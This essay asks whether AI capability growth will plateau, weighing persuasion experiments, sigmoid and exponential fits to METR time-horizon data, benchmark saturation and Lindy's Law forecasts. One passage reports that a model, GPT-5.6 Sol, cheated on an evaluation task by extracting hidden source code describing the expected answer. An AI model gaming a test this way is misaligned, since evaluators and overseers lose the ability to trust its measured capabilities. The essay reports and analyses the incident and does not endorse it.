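The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead afterwards.

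The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a coached debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead disappeared and it tied with the debaters. So it may not argue any better than the best people, sentence for sentence. Speed mattered here, though Narayanan and Kapoor think it is irrelevant to most work. It let the AI make about three times as many factual claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

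In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. In a follow-up months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. Whether this is true of persuasion depends on how literally one takes the prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interests. Giving up a few pence for a good cause hardly counts, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier test with a £20 bonus. Nobody has run an ethical experiment in which an AI tries to talk people into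 something that would really harm them. But their reason for the prediction, that trained people are already near the limit of what persuasion can do, now looks wrong, at least for text conversations.

### A ceiling on one task and a ceiling on capability

AI could make forecasting much more useful even if it never became more accurate than superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks to give an answer. An equally accurate AI could answer questions that nobody would hire a team to answer, and update its answers every hour.

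A ceiling on one task also need not limit performance on others. Suppose an AI succeeds 60 per cent of the time on each of 100 tasks. If 20 of them have a ceiling at 60 per cent and the other 80 can reach 100, its average could still rise to 92 per cent. A ceiling matters much more when a job can't succeed without the limited task. If a trading strategy works only when a forecast is correct, and the forecast can be correct only 60 per cent of the time, the strategy will fail 40 per cent of the time even if the AI does everything else perfectly.

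There is often another way to do the job. A farmer who can't know in March whether August will be dry can store water or plant a crop that survives drought. An AI with no better forecast might still breed a hardier crop, though it would have to wait for the plants to grow.

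## What past growth says about a plateau

The limits on chips, data and individual tasks don't establish when AI progress will plateau, so some researchers have tried to estimate the date from past progress. Growth should slow as it approaches a ceiling, but how early anyone could notice the slowdown depends on the shape of the growth curve.

### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

An exponential always grows at the same percentage rate. In the logistic curve, the simplest sigmoid, the rate falls as the curve rises:

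growth rate = k × (1 − y/L)

where y is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the rate at the very start. The table applies this to something that at first doubles every four months, which is roughly how fast METR's time horizon has grown lately.

| Level as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate | Growth left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
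| 1% | 99% | 4.04 months | 100 times |
| 10% | 90% | 4.4 months | 10 times |
| 25% | 75% | 5.3 months | 4 times |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 2 times |
| 90% | 10% | 40 months | 1.1 times |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time is less than two weeks longer than at the start. That difference is too small to detect in METR's data, because the error in a time horizon has usually been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). The slowdown becomes obvious at around half the ceiling, the inflection point, when only one more doubling is left. So if no slowdown is visible, AI is probably more than one doubling away from a ceiling on that measure, but the ceiling could be only three or four doublings away.

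### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the inflection point might already have passed. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had reported earlier that such a curve would reach its inflection point only in the distant future.

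This date implies a low ceiling of about four hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 137 minutes that August. The fitted curve must therefore pass through roughly two hours in June, and a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point.

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for the recent growth. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

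horizon = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning)

The base is what a model can do without special training in reasoning, and the second part is what it gains from learning to reason step by step before it answers. Each follows its own sigmoid. Suppose the base rises a hundredfold and flattens just as reasoning begins a hundredfold rise. Their product then grows 10,000-fold, and someone who plotted only the total might see one long exponential. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, learning to reason was a large gain that developers can make only once, and growth will level off unless they find another breakthrough of similar size.

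Ge and colleagues favour the sigmoid because its average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the errors in minutes, so the most recent models count for far more than the others. Missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10 per cent adds 188 to the total squared error, while predicting eight minutes for GPT-4 instead of four adds only 16. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts the same at any length.

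Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't fair, and one of their results shows how unfair it is. When they used exponentials for both parts of their model, the error was 2,875. METR's curve is that model with b set to zero, so the model's best fit can't be worse than METR's. Its error was larger because they fitted it to success rates on the tasks but then measured its errors in minutes. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether growth is slowing. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to prove that a plateau is coming.

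### What later models did

| Model | When METR reported it | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | perhaps 3.5 hours, perhaps 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | from about 11 hours to more than 270 |

Ge and colleagues' simple sigmoid failed 11 days after the date on their preprint, when METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon three times as long as the curve's ceiling. Their two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and METR's measurements had become much less reliable by then.

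According to METR (2026), only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. A few long tasks can therefore change the result a great deal. When METR (2026) reviewed its methods, it recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only tasks that had never been public. The horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still well above four hours.

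The same review found that a better performance can produce a shorter horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it doesn't fall to 50 per cent until the tasks are very long. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, and it reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

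Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the lowest estimate could look like a plateau and the highest like explosive growth, though both come from the same test. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

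Fithian's October 2026 analysis found little difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but Fithian doesn't dispute the exponential growth. The horizons are estimated without using the models' release dates, so the trend isn't built into the method. A separate ability score, which doesn't assume that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans, also follows METR's figures almost exactly. But Fithian warns that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or quickly among tasks longer than those in the present suite. If 100-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, the horizon would jump without much improvement in the models. If they were far harder, the horizon would seem to stall while the models kept improving.

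METR's November update adds tasks that would take people much longer. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can still be improving at tasks they are weak at. In earlier work, METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software but followed a similar exponential trend. A 64-fold gap is six doublings, which would take two years at one doubling every four months.

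### What a saturated benchmark can show

Most benchmarks report a percentage of correct answers, which can't exceed 100, so their scores flatten even if ability keeps rising. Suppose a model's odds of answering a typical question correctly multiply by 2.7 with every generation. If the first generation scores 50 per cent, the next four score 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, even though the odds grow at a constant rate.

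When scores level off near the maximum, the test has become too easy to show what the model could do on a harder one. A plateau at 40 per cent would be better evidence that progress is slowing, provided that the questions were sound and developers were still trying to raise their scores. Very hard tests can also mislead, because scores can stay near zero for years while models improve steadily, then rise sharply once the models are good enough to answer typical questions.

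The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by linking many tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score therefore rose by about 10, then 11, then 16 points a year, so the public figures show no sign of a plateau.

The index agrees fairly well with the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra correspond to a horizon about 11 times as long. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would become about 9.5 times as long over the 13 months between the two models. Both measures rose faster after 2024 than before. But they rely mainly on tests that a computer can score, so their agreement is weak evidence about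 other kinds of work.

### Four curves that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves, including one with a ceiling, to METR's results. The curves match the past results about equally well but give different forecasts. The table shows their average forecasts for when AI will succeed half the time at tasks of two lengths. Some forecasters use the longer length as a threshold for fully automated programming.

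| Shape of growth | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, slightly faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, steadily accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher objected that most of these curves would fit badly if Moss included models from before 2024. Moss added them, and all four still fitted about equally well. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, but he couldn't estimate that date from the data. His analysis predates Opus 4.6, whose long horizon probably counts against a very low ceiling but can't rule out a higher one.

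*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that AI time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. It measures how long a task can be before AI becomes less reliable than people, whereas METR fixes the success rate at 50 per cent. This horizon has risen more steeply than METR's, but the essay concedes that METR's measure so far gives little support to faster-than-exponential growth.

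### Alexander's rule for a trend nobody understands

If the data can't settle whether a plateau is near, a forecast needs some other basis. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Alexander says that a forecaster who expects AI to level off should either explain what will cause it or admit to not knowing. He lists premature forecasts of levelling off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and official forecasters kept expecting solar power's growth to level off the following year. He puts Ge and colleagues' paper first on the list, which is a little harsh, since they called a plateau plausible rather than certain.

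For someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which says that it will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years earlier. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will end within two years only if the seven years so far are more than 7/9 of the total. The chance of that is

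1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22 per cent

By the same reasoning, there is an even chance that the trend lasts at least another seven years. Seven years is the median, though Alexander calls it the average. The formula gives so much weight to extremely long trends that the mean is infinite.

The 22 per cent depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
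|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Large-scale language models, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Models trained to reason, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% |

Ge and colleagues would choose the last row, since they think reasoning has driven most of the recent growth. We can't use Lindy's Law to determine which row is right, so it doesn't resolve their disagreement with Alexander.

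It also leaves out what people know, such as that growth in AI spending will probably have to slow within a few years. If we were sure that this would end the trend within seven years, we could rule out the longer half of the possibilities, and the chance of an end within two years would double to 44 per cent. That is probably too high, because better algorithms might keep capability growing after spending slowed. Alexander would accept this kind of adjustment, because he proposes the rule only for people who reject more detailed models.

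His list of failures is also one-sided, since some trends do stop abruptly. Processor clock speeds rose several thousandfold between 1971 and 2004 and have not doubled since. In 2004, Lindy's Law would have given about a 6 per cent chance of the trend ending within two years. One such case doesn't refute the rule, which allows for unlikely endings, but it shows that a long record of growth doesn't guarantee more. Chips still kept improving by other means, such as running several processors side by side.

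### If today's method runs out

Alexander considers such changes of method in another essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), aimed at people who think language models can't lead to AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away. He lists the main steps that led to today's models, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason at length in 2024, and applies Lindy's Law to the next step. The transformer is nine years old, so the law gives an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, it gives an even chance within sixteen years and a 25 per cent chance within about five.

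He expects progress to resume quickly after a breakthrough. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to build up their computing power. Like Ord, he thinks the next method could use today's data centres. Companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives while language models keep improving. If the models stopped improving, he thinks a few months of confusion would follow while laboratories tried the ideas they had neglected.

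Those few months are hard to reconcile with his own rule, which gives a 22 per cent chance that the present trend ends within two years and a 64 per cent chance (9/14) that nothing as important as the transformer appears within five. If the two are independent, there is about a 14 per cent chance of a gap lasting at least three years. Alexander could reply that they aren't independent, since a stall would lead thousands of researchers to look for alternatives, and AI might help them. But the longest gap in his list lasted 43 years, from 1967 to 2010. A gap that long seems unlikely now that there are far more researchers and much faster computers, but it is a reason to doubt that a replacement will be ready when developers need it.

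### What forecasters expect

The case for acceleration became stronger in November, when METR published its report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it.

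Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. But he notes that the speed-up is clear only when the data include unreleased models. With public models alone, one could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. METR is also cautious, because its index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published report.

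Naam expects much slower progress in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* says that the length of research tasks inside OpenAI that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam thinks the benchmarks mislead because real work is messier than tasks a computer can score. He calls the systems impressive and doesn't claim that they have stopped improving. He and Mowshowitz could both be right about the work they describe if practice on checkable tasks improves performance elsewhere only slowly.

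Other researchers expect the present method to reach a limit regardless of past growth. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models won't by itself produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. LeCun's claim is about how far language models can go, so steady growth up to that limit wouldn't contradict him.
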